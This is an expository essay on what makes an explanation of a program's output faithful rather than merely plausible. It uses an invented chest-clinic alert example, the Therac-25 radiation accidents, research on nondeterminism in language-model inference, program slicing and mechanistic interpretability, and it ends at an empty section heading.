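# True explanations of software behaviour: what they require and how to tell them from plausible rationales

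## What an explanation of a program's output claims

An explanation of a program's output is an account of why the program gave that result for those inputs. Software that informs decisions about people often comes with such explanations. For example, a hospital program that flags a patient may list findings as the reasons for the flag, and a clinician or a reviewer at a regulator then has to decide how far to rely on that list. The listed reasons can be wrong even when the program was right to flag the patient. Computer scientists and philosophers of science have both studied what separates a correct account of how a system reached a result from one that people merely find convincing. They use different words for much the same distinctions, and a small invented example helps to keep the terms distinct.

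### Two programs that agree on every record

Imagine a program for a chest clinic that computes a score for each patient and raises an alert when the score is at least 0.5. It uses two facts. S is 1 if staff took the X-ray with a portable scanner, and 0 if they used the fixed one. O is 1 if the patient's oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen) is below 92%, and 0 otherwise. Program A computes

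score = 0.1 + 0.5·S + 0.2·O

and program B has the same form with the two weights swapped:

score = 0.1 + 0.2·S + 0.5·O

| Portable scanner (S) | Low oxygen (O) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8, alert | 0.8, alert |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1, no alert | 0.1, no alert |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6, alert | 0.3, no alert |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3, no alert | 0.6, alert |

Suppose the clinic uses the portable scanner only for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, and that all of those patients, and no others, have low oxygen. Then its records contain only the top two rows. The programs give the same outputs on those rows, so the clinic can't tell from past outputs which one it has bought.

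Now suppose the vendor attaches the sentence "the alert is due to low oxygen" to each alert. The sentence is true of program B, because the scanner alone would leave the score at 0.3, but false of program A, whose alerts depend only on the scanner in every row of the table. It sounds equally plausible in both cases, and more plausible than the truth about A, because a clinician has good reason to care about oxygen and hardly any to care which machine took the picture. If the portable scanner breaks and a patient with low oxygen goes to the fixed machine, program A gives 0.3 and no alert appears. Staff who believed the sentence would take the missing alert as reassurance.

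A person who asks about one of program A's alerts could get any of four answers. A trace records the steps and intermediate values of that run: S = 1, O = 1, 0.5 from the scanner term, 0.2 from the oxygen term, a total of 0.8, a comparison with 0.5, an alert. A faithful explanation correctly describes how the program reached its result. In this case, the portable scanner was enough to carry the score past the threshold, and low oxygen added 0.2 that was not needed for the alert. A plausible rationale, such as the vendor's sentence, is an account that people find convincing, whether or not the program worked that way. A justification gives reasons for accepting the result, even if those reasons did not produce it. For example, a patient whose saturation is below 92% may well need attention soon, so staff should check on them regardless of how the alert was produced.

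The differences between these are clear with program A but easy to miss with program B, where a single remark about oxygen is convincing, correct about the program and a decent reason to act.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. A normative reason is a consideration that favours an action, and a motivating reason is the one for which somebody actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor may bring it in because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The entry adds a third category, the reason that explains an action. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, but she was never unfaithful, so the explanatory reason is his belief that she was. Program A multiplies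 and adds without acting on any considerations, so it has no motivating reasons. The other two categories still apply. Low oxygen is a normative reason to see the patient, and the scanner is the explanatory reason for the alert. Whether a clinician needs anything beyond the normative reason is disputed.

People also disagree about whether a trace is already an explanation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) discusses a car navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a radio message about an accident. The message log contains that fact, but Bohlender and Köhl hold that the log explains nothing to an average driver, who cannot make sense of it, whereas a symbol on the map might. They define an explanation relative to a particular aspect of a system and a particular group of people,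 and it must make a representative member of that group understand, not merely feel that they have understood. A good story is not enough either, since they require a faithful explanation to carry the relevant information about the thing explained without misrepresenting it.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that explaining a program's output is separate from making it understandable. Their example is a neural network (a program built from many layers of simple weighted units) that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. In their view, a list of every weight, connection and input value, together with the rule that the network assigns the most probable class, explains the classification, even if few people could follow the list.

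Much of this disagreement is about what to call an explanation, but it has practical consequences. A vendor who hands over the weights has explained the product in Erasmus and colleagues' usage, but has explained nothing to the clinician in Bohlender and Köhl's. Neither usage supports the sentence about low oxygen when the clinic is running program A.

### Convincing people and being right about the program

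The now familiar contrast between "faithful" and "plausible" explanations comes from research on language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They complain that many papers fail to distinguish the two, or measure one and report the other. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, descriptive accuracy, transparency and trustworthiness, and some documents just use "explainability" and leave the reader to assume that faithfulness is meant.

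They use a courtroom example to show why faithfulness matters. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the program reached the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, they write, that "may be the worst-case scenario". The judge may then weigh the prediction by considerations that had no part in it, without the caution that an unconvincing explanation would have prompted.

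Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because people who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The two chest programs support this argument. Physicians shown the sentence "the alert is due to low oxygen" will judge it against what they know of lungs. The sentence is the same for both programs, so the physicians' ratings will also be the same and cannot indicate which program is running. Comparing the explanation with the reasons a good doctor would have given fails in the same way, because those reasons concern what the program ought to have done. A faithful explanation of a mistaken alert has to explain the mistake, so it may well look odd to a doctor.

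An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users soon do better with the highlights than without, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. The example is artificial, as they admit, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the program is right will help users in this way to some extent. If clinicians in a trial perform better with explanations switched on, that is evidence that the explanations help, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

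Jacovi and Goldberg also think the standard should be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process, so it loses information, and somebody will always find an input on which the two diverge. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. That seems right for a large network. Still, an explanation can leave things out without getting them wrong, and how much it may omit depends on what it is supposed to explain. "Program A raises an alert exactly when staff used the portable scanner" leaves out the starting value of 0.1, both weights and oxygen, but it is true in all four rows of the table. It would fail as an explanation of the score.

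### How it could work and how it does work

The definition of faithfulness rests on the phrase "reasoning process", and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Philosophers of science have a better worked-out notion, the mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) draws it from biology and defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from set-up conditions to finishing conditions. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the far side and so depolarise the second cell. The entities here are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. On this view, to explain a result is to describe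 how the entities and activities produce it from start to finish, and the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next.

Program A is easy to describe completely. Its parts are two inputs, two weights, a starting value, a total and a threshold, and it multiplies, adds and compares, in that order. Commercial descriptions of software often have gaps, covered by what Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls filler terms. These are words such as "process", "encode" and "represent" when they stand for an activity that nobody has specified. They do no harm as acknowledged placeholders, but people who forget that a term was provisional have "only an illusion of understanding". The statement that a product "processes the scan and the patient's data to identify risk" uses a filler term where it should describe the mechanism.

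A description of a mechanism also has to stop at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues say that each field stops at the parts and activities it treats as unproblematic, so a molecular biologist will not normally go down to quantum physics to explain a chemical bond. Erasmus and colleagues apply this to the 18-layer mammogram network. They stop at its units, layers and signals, and see no need to go on to the chip's circuits until there is some sign that the classifications depend on them. Likewise, an explanation of program A's alert doesn't need to include transistors unless the chip miscalculates.

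An explanation can do all of this and still be false. Machamer and colleagues point out that a description of a mechanism may show how something possibly works, how it plausibly works or how it actually works, and that all of these can make the result intelligible. Their example is a theory from 1954 about how proteins form. Proteins are chains of amino acids in a definite order, and the physicist George Gamow proposed that the amino acids line up by dropping into differently shaped holes in the DNA helix. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule, to fit evidence that proteins do not form directly on DNA. The theory had real parts, a comprehensible activity and the right end product. Then researchers found that the RNA of ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA is, had very similar sequences across species whose DNA differed greatly, so the holes could hardly differ enough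 to account for the different proteins. The true mechanism depends on messenger RNA and chemical bonding between matching bases. Anybody who had learned the theory of the holes would have felt that they understood protein synthesis and could have explained step by step how the order came about, but their explanation would have been wrong.

A model can reproduce a system's outputs without explaining how the system produces them. Craver's example is a slide rule, a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiplies quite well but does not explain how people multiply. For him, an explanatory model must have components that correspond to components of the real system. By that test, program B is a how-possibly account of program A, because it matches every record in the clinic but multiplies O by 0.5, a step that A lacks. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research on evaluating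 explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, though they do not endorse this assumption themselves. The slide rule is evidence against it, since adding two lengths can give the same product as working through a times table.

Craver gives a practical reason for wanting an account of the actual mechanism, even when another account fits all the data. Knowing the mechanism lets people work out what would happen under changed conditions, including those in which the familiar pattern breaks down. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the floor. Three of seven learned to do it, apparently by a rule of thumb about which end to push from. When Povinelli turned the tube over, they kept following the rule, although the trap was now on top and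 harmless. Clinic staff who explain program A by oxygen have a similar rule of thumb, which will work for as long as sick patients and portable scanners go together.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausible" to mean convincing, but in the literature on mechanisms it can mean likely to be correct. *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models* (2013) uses the second sense and argues that the amount of detail in a model and its chance of being right vary independently. A model can be "highly detailed but plainly wrong". For example, "low oxygen contributed 0.5 of the 0.8" is more detailed than "the alert is due to low oxygen", but it is no less mistaken about program A.

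### Fixing the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats it as a truism that every mechanism is a mechanism of something, so what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the thing being explained. Nobody can therefore judge whether an explanation is true before knowing which question it answers, and the question people ask about software is usually less definite than it sounds.

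Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", even when the person asking leaves out the second half. In his example, a peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to stock food. They need not disagree, because the drought explains why there is famine this year rather than in other years, and the failure to stock food explains why there is famine in India rather than in other countries. Lipton proposes that we explain such a contrast by citing a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative.

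For the patient with low oxygen and a portable scan, program A gives 0.8. The scanner explains why there is an alert rather than none. Low oxygen explains why the score is 0.8 rather than 0.6, since it adds 0.2. Both together explain why the score is 0.8 rather than 0.1. So "due to low oxygen" is a false answer to why there is an alert, but a true answer to why the score is 0.8 rather than 0.6. A vendor could defend the sentence by correctly pointing out that low oxygen raised the score, but this doesn't explain the alert the clinician was looking at.

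The right explanation also depends on whether the question is about one run or all runs. Suppose the vendor adds a rule to program A that raises an alert for every patient over 80. The scanner still explains the alert for a man of 60, but it is no longer true that all the program's alerts come from the scanner. Other questions are about the program's design, such as why the scanner has a weight of 0.5. The answer depends on how the developers built the program, and even a perfect trace of a run won't contain it.

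Explaining a network's accuracy is different from explaining one of its outputs. Erasmus and colleagues explain a single classification by the mammogram network through its weights and inputs, but they explain its general reliability through its training on 41,479 mammograms. In clinical use, the network agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories of density. That figure and the training behind it may help to explain why the network is usually right, but they don't tell a radiologist why it classified a particular image as "dense".

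Explanations depend on the question being asked, but that doesn't make every explanation true for somebody. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the audience a large role. They judge an explanation by whether it enables its audience to draw the inferences that their purpose requires. A cheetah's speed can be explained by its muscles, the prey it hunts or its ancestry, and which explanation is best depends on who is asking and what for. Even by this standard, the sentence about oxygen fails with program A, since a clinician will infer from it that the next patient with low oxygen will set off an alert, and with the fixed scanner that inference is wrong. Craver makes the point more generally. The context determines which information is relevant, but whether a given piece of information is relevant in that context is an objective matter.

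Lipton's account also shows why we cannot tell the two programs apart from the clinic's own records. The natural way to find what made the difference is to compare a patient who had an alert with one who did not but who is alike in every respect but one. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. The clinic has no such pair, because its patients with alerts differ from the others in both scanner and oxygen. Lipton remarks that people would really like to compare a case with itself, with one thing changed, but in ordinary life they have to use a similar case instead. With software they can often make the comparison they want, by running the program again on the same patient's data with a single input changed.

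An explanation needs to make a claim definite enough to check. For the chest clinic, the claim might be that in program A, the portable scanner made the difference between an alert and no alert for this patient. That claim is true, but the same claim about program B is false.

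## Reproducing and tracing the run that gave the result

A claim about one alert is a claim about one run of the program. To check it, a reviewer has to reproduce that run, using the same software and inputs and getting the same result. The reviewer can then look inside the run and change one thing at a time. If nobody can repeat the run and nobody recorded it, an explanation of the result is a guess, even if it comes from people who know the product well.

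### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode, and a patient could get far too much radiation if the beam came on at the X-ray current without the X-ray equipment in place. The previous model had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

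In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected a momentary failure in a microswitch that reported the turntable's position to the computer. They found some support for this theory when they wired in the fault by hand, because one wrong bit in the three-bit position signal could leave the computer with an ambiguous position. AECL changed the design and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". Yet AECL conceded in its final report on the accident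 that it could "only suspect" the cause. The company had acted as though its engineers had established the cause of the overdose, when they had shown only a possible one.

The explanation then discouraged further investigation. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment on a modified Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that the staff considered several possible causes: the slotted trays that shaped the beam, her chemotherapy, and her heating pad, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed she had been overdosed because AECL had added safety devices and given a figure for how much safer the machine had become.

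In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of 202. The patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months later. Two AECL engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. AECL then suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, the same message appeared, and another patient received a fatal overdose.

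This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got Malfunction 54 to appear. The overdose occurred only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as people do after typing hundreds of them. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

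The software's part in the accidents then became clear. One task in the program used the operator's entry to set up the beam, and another used it to position the turntable. Setting the beam's magnets took about eight seconds, and after an initial check the program did not detect edits made during that time. An operator who changed X-ray to electron within the eight seconds could move the turntable to its electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected entry. The radiation overloaded the dose monitors, so they gave a low reading.

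An exact account of the Tyler accidents had to include typing speed, which nobody had thought of as an input to the machine. Evidence other than a reproduction can also point to a cause. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose probably came from software too, because it resembled a second accident at Yakima in 1987, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed to a different software defect. They note that investigators could not reproduce either accident. These conclusions rest on resemblance and on reading the code, whereas anybody with a Therac-25 who typed fast enough could check the explanation for Tyler.

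Leveson and Turner also object to accounts that blame only "a software error". The error explains why the beam and the turntable did not match, but not why nothing stopped the beam. The older Therac-20 had the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and eventually traced this to their unusual ways of editing. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off.

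### What a log has to hold

People can always blame a software error in such a machine on a temporary hardware fault. Leveson and Turner point out that unless the machine saves its internal state, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave the software wrong information, the software sent a wrong command, or the machinery malfunctioned on its own. When users asked for a printed audit trail in 1987, AECL's representative replied that the computer did not have enough memory for one, and that users could not have the source code.

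Memory rarely limits logging now, but vendors still have to decide what to save. A run can be repeated exactly only if the log covers everything the result depends on.

| What to record | Example for the chest clinic | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the program received them | Saturation of 91%, scanner code, age | Staff correct the patient's record after the alert |
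| Versions of the program, its libraries and any model | Build number, file of weights | An update changes the calculation |
| Settings | Alert threshold of 0.5 | The hospital has since moved the threshold |
| Stored state | Earlier alerts, if the program silences repeats | The same inputs give a different result on a second visit |
| Timing and order of events | When each reading arrived | The fault appears only at a certain speed, as at Tyler |
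| Random seed and the state of the random number generator | None for program A | The program makes different random choices |
| Steps around a model | Data extraction query, retrieved documents, full prompt | The model receives different material |
| Hardware and number format | Type and number of processors | Sums round differently |
| Intermediate values and the output | Score of 0.8, alert | Nobody can tell whether the repeat followed the same path |

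Inputs can be hard to reproduce because hospital records change. Suppose program A raised an alert from a saturation of 91%, and a nurse later changed this reading to 95% because the sensor had slipped. A reviewer who reruns the program on the current record gets a score of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The alert still appears, so the reviewer may not notice that this is a different run without checking the logged score. In a product with a language model, the same problem can arise before the model runs, in the query that pulls notes from the record, the search that selects guidelines or the template that assembles the prompt. Rules applied after the model also matter, since a vendor may use a separate threshold to convert the model's answer into an alert.

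Some inputs are easier to save than to reproduce. If a program queries an outside database or draws random numbers, the log can store the database's answers and the numbers, and a replay can supply them at the same points in the run.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a sampler uses those scores to pick one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, so the same model with the same prompt should produce the same text.

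Running a language model again on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its answer, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common occurring 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

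Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A graphics processor has many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual calculations for producing text do not depend on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against the plausible explanation many people had given for the varying answers, that the unpredictable finishing order changes the order of addition and therefore the sums.

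A model's answers depend on how many requests the server handles together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, the processor may save time by splitting it between two cores, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each core can be kept busy with whole rows, so one core adds a, b, c and d in sequence. Because of rounding, the two sums can differ in their last digits. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may change too. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the answers seem to them to vary for no reason.

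The model wrote "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York" because of other people's traffic on the server. The prompt was the same every time, so it can't explain the difference. The traffic could change the output only because the model scored the two continuations almost equally.

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by replacing the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

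Later work has looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a repeatable answer can force the whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it periodically against a repeatable calculation and going back when the two disagree. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast routines but process each prompt separately and then pad the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so the sums always divide the same way. Their system produces 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant serving, but it does not guarantee the same answer on different hardware or software versions.

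Batch size is only one source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter responses, especially from models that write out long reasoning. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied what happens when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began the same way, with requests sent one at a time so that batches could not vary. Fixing the random seed does not prevent any of these variations. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choices in sampling, and that differences in arithmetic need separate measures.

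A product's "deterministic" setting may therefore not be enough. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal, that two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state must give identical logits and tokens at every position both reach, provided the model, number formats and relevant software and hardware are fixed. The researchers tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, in two configurations each. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with the model Llama3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B. When the researchers varied how the server split up a long prompt, vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons. Different logits will often still lead to the same text, so users would notice mismatches less often than these tests found them.

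Their own server, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they have a computer-checked proof that it will always match under stated assumptions. It is still slower than the standard modes. Qin and colleagues point out that repeatable answers need not be correct, since a server that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

A vendor without such a server can at least log the tokens that the model wrote. Feeding them back in keeps a replay on the original text, so small differences cannot grow into a different answer. The internal numbers may still differ slightly from those in the original run. When Qin and colleagues did something similar in one of their tests, only 53 of 384 sets of logits matched exactly for Llama3.1-8B with vLLM's standard settings. I expect close agreement to be enough for most questions about why a product gave some answer,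 but a reviewer should know that the replay only approximates the original run.

### Following one value back through the run

Once a reviewer can reproduce a run, they can step through its trace in a debugger, which pauses the program after each statement. Program A takes only a few steps, but commercial software may take many millions, most of them unrelated to the result in question.

Mark Weiser's *Program Slicing* (1981) gave a systematic way to discard irrelevant statements. The reviewer chooses a value at some point in the program and works backwards, keeping only the statements that could have affected it. These form a slice, a smaller program that still gives the chosen value whenever the original would. Weiser found in a later experiment that programmers do this in their heads when they debug unfamiliar code, even when the relevant lines are far apart.

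Here is program A with the extra rule for patients over 80 and two lines that serve the display.

```
1  S = 1 if the scanner is portable, otherwise 0
2  O = 1 if saturation is below 92%, otherwise 0
3  score = 0.1 + 0.5·S + 0.2·O
4  alert = yes if score is at least 0.5, otherwise no
5  if age is over 80: alert = yes
6  colour = red if O is 1, otherwise grey
7  seen = seen + 1
```

Slicing for the final value of "alert" starts at the bottom of the program. Line 7 counts patients and line 6 colours the oxygen reading on the screen. Neither changes the alert, so the slice leaves them out. Line 5 stays because it can set the alert. Line 4 also stays, and it needs the score from line 3, which needs S and O from lines 1 and 2. The slice is therefore lines 1 to 5. The slice for "colour" is lines 2 and 6. The colour has no effect on the alert, though a clinician who sees a red oxygen reading beside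 an alert might connect the two.

This slice covers every possible patient. Korel and Laski's *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988) narrowed the method to a single run. For a woman of 85, line 5 sets the final value without using the score, so her dynamic slice is line 5 alone. An explanation of how the program set her alert should therefore cite her age. For a man of 60, line 5 has no effect, and his slice is lines 1 to 4.

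A slice can still contain too much. If the man had a portable scan and low oxygen, his slice includes line 2 because its value went into the score, although the alert would have appeared without it. Slicing traces where values went, but it takes a further test to find out whether they made a difference. A dynamic slice can also leave out something the reviewer needs. If a woman of 60 had low oxygen, a fixed scanner and no alert, her slice would omit line 5 because that line set nothing, even though she got no alert partly because she was too young for the rule.

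Andrew Ko and Brad Myers built a tool called the Whyline that answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about a program's output. It records a run and lets the programmer point at something in the output and choose a question from a menu. For a "why did" question, it works backwards through the recorded run, much as dynamic slicing does. For a "why didn't" question, it looks for the code that could have produced the missing result and for what kept that code from running. With ordinary debuggers, programmers have to guess where to look, and Ko and Myers argued that they usually guess wrong.

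*Designing the Whyline* (2004) tested a version of the tool built into Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds, by comparing identical debugging situations from sessions with and without it. The Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of nearly 8 and helped people complete 40% more tasks. *Debugging Reinvented* (2008) introduced a version for Java. On the one task tested, novices with the Whyline were twice as fast as experts without it. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), participants investigated two real bug reports from an open-source project, using either the Whyline or a conventional debugger. Those with the Whyline succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast.

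The participants were programmers looking for bugs, so the numbers may not apply to clinicians asking about alerts. But the programmers did have to find the real cause of a fault.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Slices require readable code and a recorded run, and a reviewer may have only one of these. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, or general rules, by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others, and that each helps to reveal different failures.

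Someone who knows the algorithm can tell when a program does not follow the rules that people think it follows. Creel's example is climate models, which combine many smaller models and accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the combined model work but have no basis in theory. These kludges may change what a model computes, so that it no longer matches its tidy description on paper. The rule for patients over 80 would create the same mismatch if the vendor's documents still described program A by its formula alone.

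Other errors lie in how the code carries out a sound algorithm. A programmer may call a standard integration function that accepts the data and returns a number with no error message, but doesn't do the calculation the programmer intended. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

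Some failures appear only in a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, and reading the code will not reveal this. Creel also counts problems with input data as failures of this kind. Programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend may use the number of previous arrests, and if police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect this even though the code works as intended. The effect of batch size on language models is similar, since the model and the code stay the same while the conditions of the run change.

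The Tyler accidents involved a mistake in the code that did harm only when the operator typed at a certain speed. A careful reader could in principle have found the mistake, but reading code has practical limits. AECL later commissioned a safety analysis that included an inspection of the software controlling the beam's scanning and energy. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the inspection found no improper paths through the code but could not give high confidence in it, partly because the code was so complex.

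The three kinds of knowledge are most clearly distinct in neural networks. Someone with the weights and the input can trace the response of every unit in a small network and predict how it will classify an image. They know how the code works and what happened in the run. But Creel points out that they still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

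## Reducing the trace to an account a person can follow

Even with a complete trace, the developers of a neural network may be unable to say how it solves its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will, but would still have to work out why storms form.

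Program A's trace was easy to read because a programmer had chosen and named S, O and the score. Nobody does this for a network. Training adjusts the weights gradually to improve the answers. Researchers call the quantities that matter in the calculation features, and these usually do not correspond to single units or weights. A reviewer with the full trace still has to reduce it to something a person can follow, and can easily introduce a falsehood in doing so.

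### Three levels of description

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks, and the levels also fit program A.

| Level | What a description covers | Program A |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The goal, and why the calculation suits it | Alert staff to patients who need attention soon |
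| Algorithmic | How the machine represents inputs and outputs, and the steps between them | Code scanner and oxygen as 1 or 0, weight them, add, compare with 0.5 |
| Implementation | How the hardware carries out the steps | Instructions that move and combine numbers in the processor |

A vendor's statement of purpose belongs to the computational level. It can be accurate without specifying the method, since programs A and B have the same purpose. Similarly, "the heart exists to pump blood" leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.

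The full trace of a network belongs to the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input. Erasmus and colleagues would accept it as an explanation, as they accept a list of weights, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

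They want an account at the algorithmic level that is "runnable", meaning detailed enough for someone to turn it into working code. "Processes the scan to identify risk" fails this test, because a programmer would have to invent the method.

### Matching the steps as well as the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. In their definition, an explanation written as an algorithm predicts values sᵢ at each layer i of the network, where the network itself has values xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of data D to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ for inputs in D.

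Suppose someone offers program B's formula as an explanation of program A. For a recorded patient with a portable scan and low oxygen, the two calculations are:

explanation: 0.1 + 0.2 (scanner) + 0.5 (oxygen) = 0.8

program A: 0.1 + 0.5 (scanner) + 0.2 (oxygen) = 0.8

The totals agree here and throughout the clinic's records, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful over those records. But you can find the wrong weights by tracing a single run for an ordinary patient, while finding them by comparing outputs would require a patient unlike any the clinic has seen.

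This comparison requires knowing which internal value stands for low oxygen, and in a network, finding that value takes much of the effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions, from work by Jacqueline Harding, for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information in its task. The activity must also be able to misrepresent, so that copying in the pattern from another input makes the network treat the current input as having a property it lacks. Carrying information is not enough by itself. In the version of program A with display lines, an observer can always tell from the colour of the oxygen reading whether oxygen is low, but the alert does not depend on the colour.

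Layers can also be the wrong places to compare. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that a network's layers need not match the steps of its method, and that researchers have found mechanisms spanning several layers. They would instead divide the model by function and require that each part's explanation let someone reconstruct what the part does, within a tolerance. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" would fail this requirement because the description, though correct, has too little detail to rebuild the part from.

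### The claim that networks contain explanations

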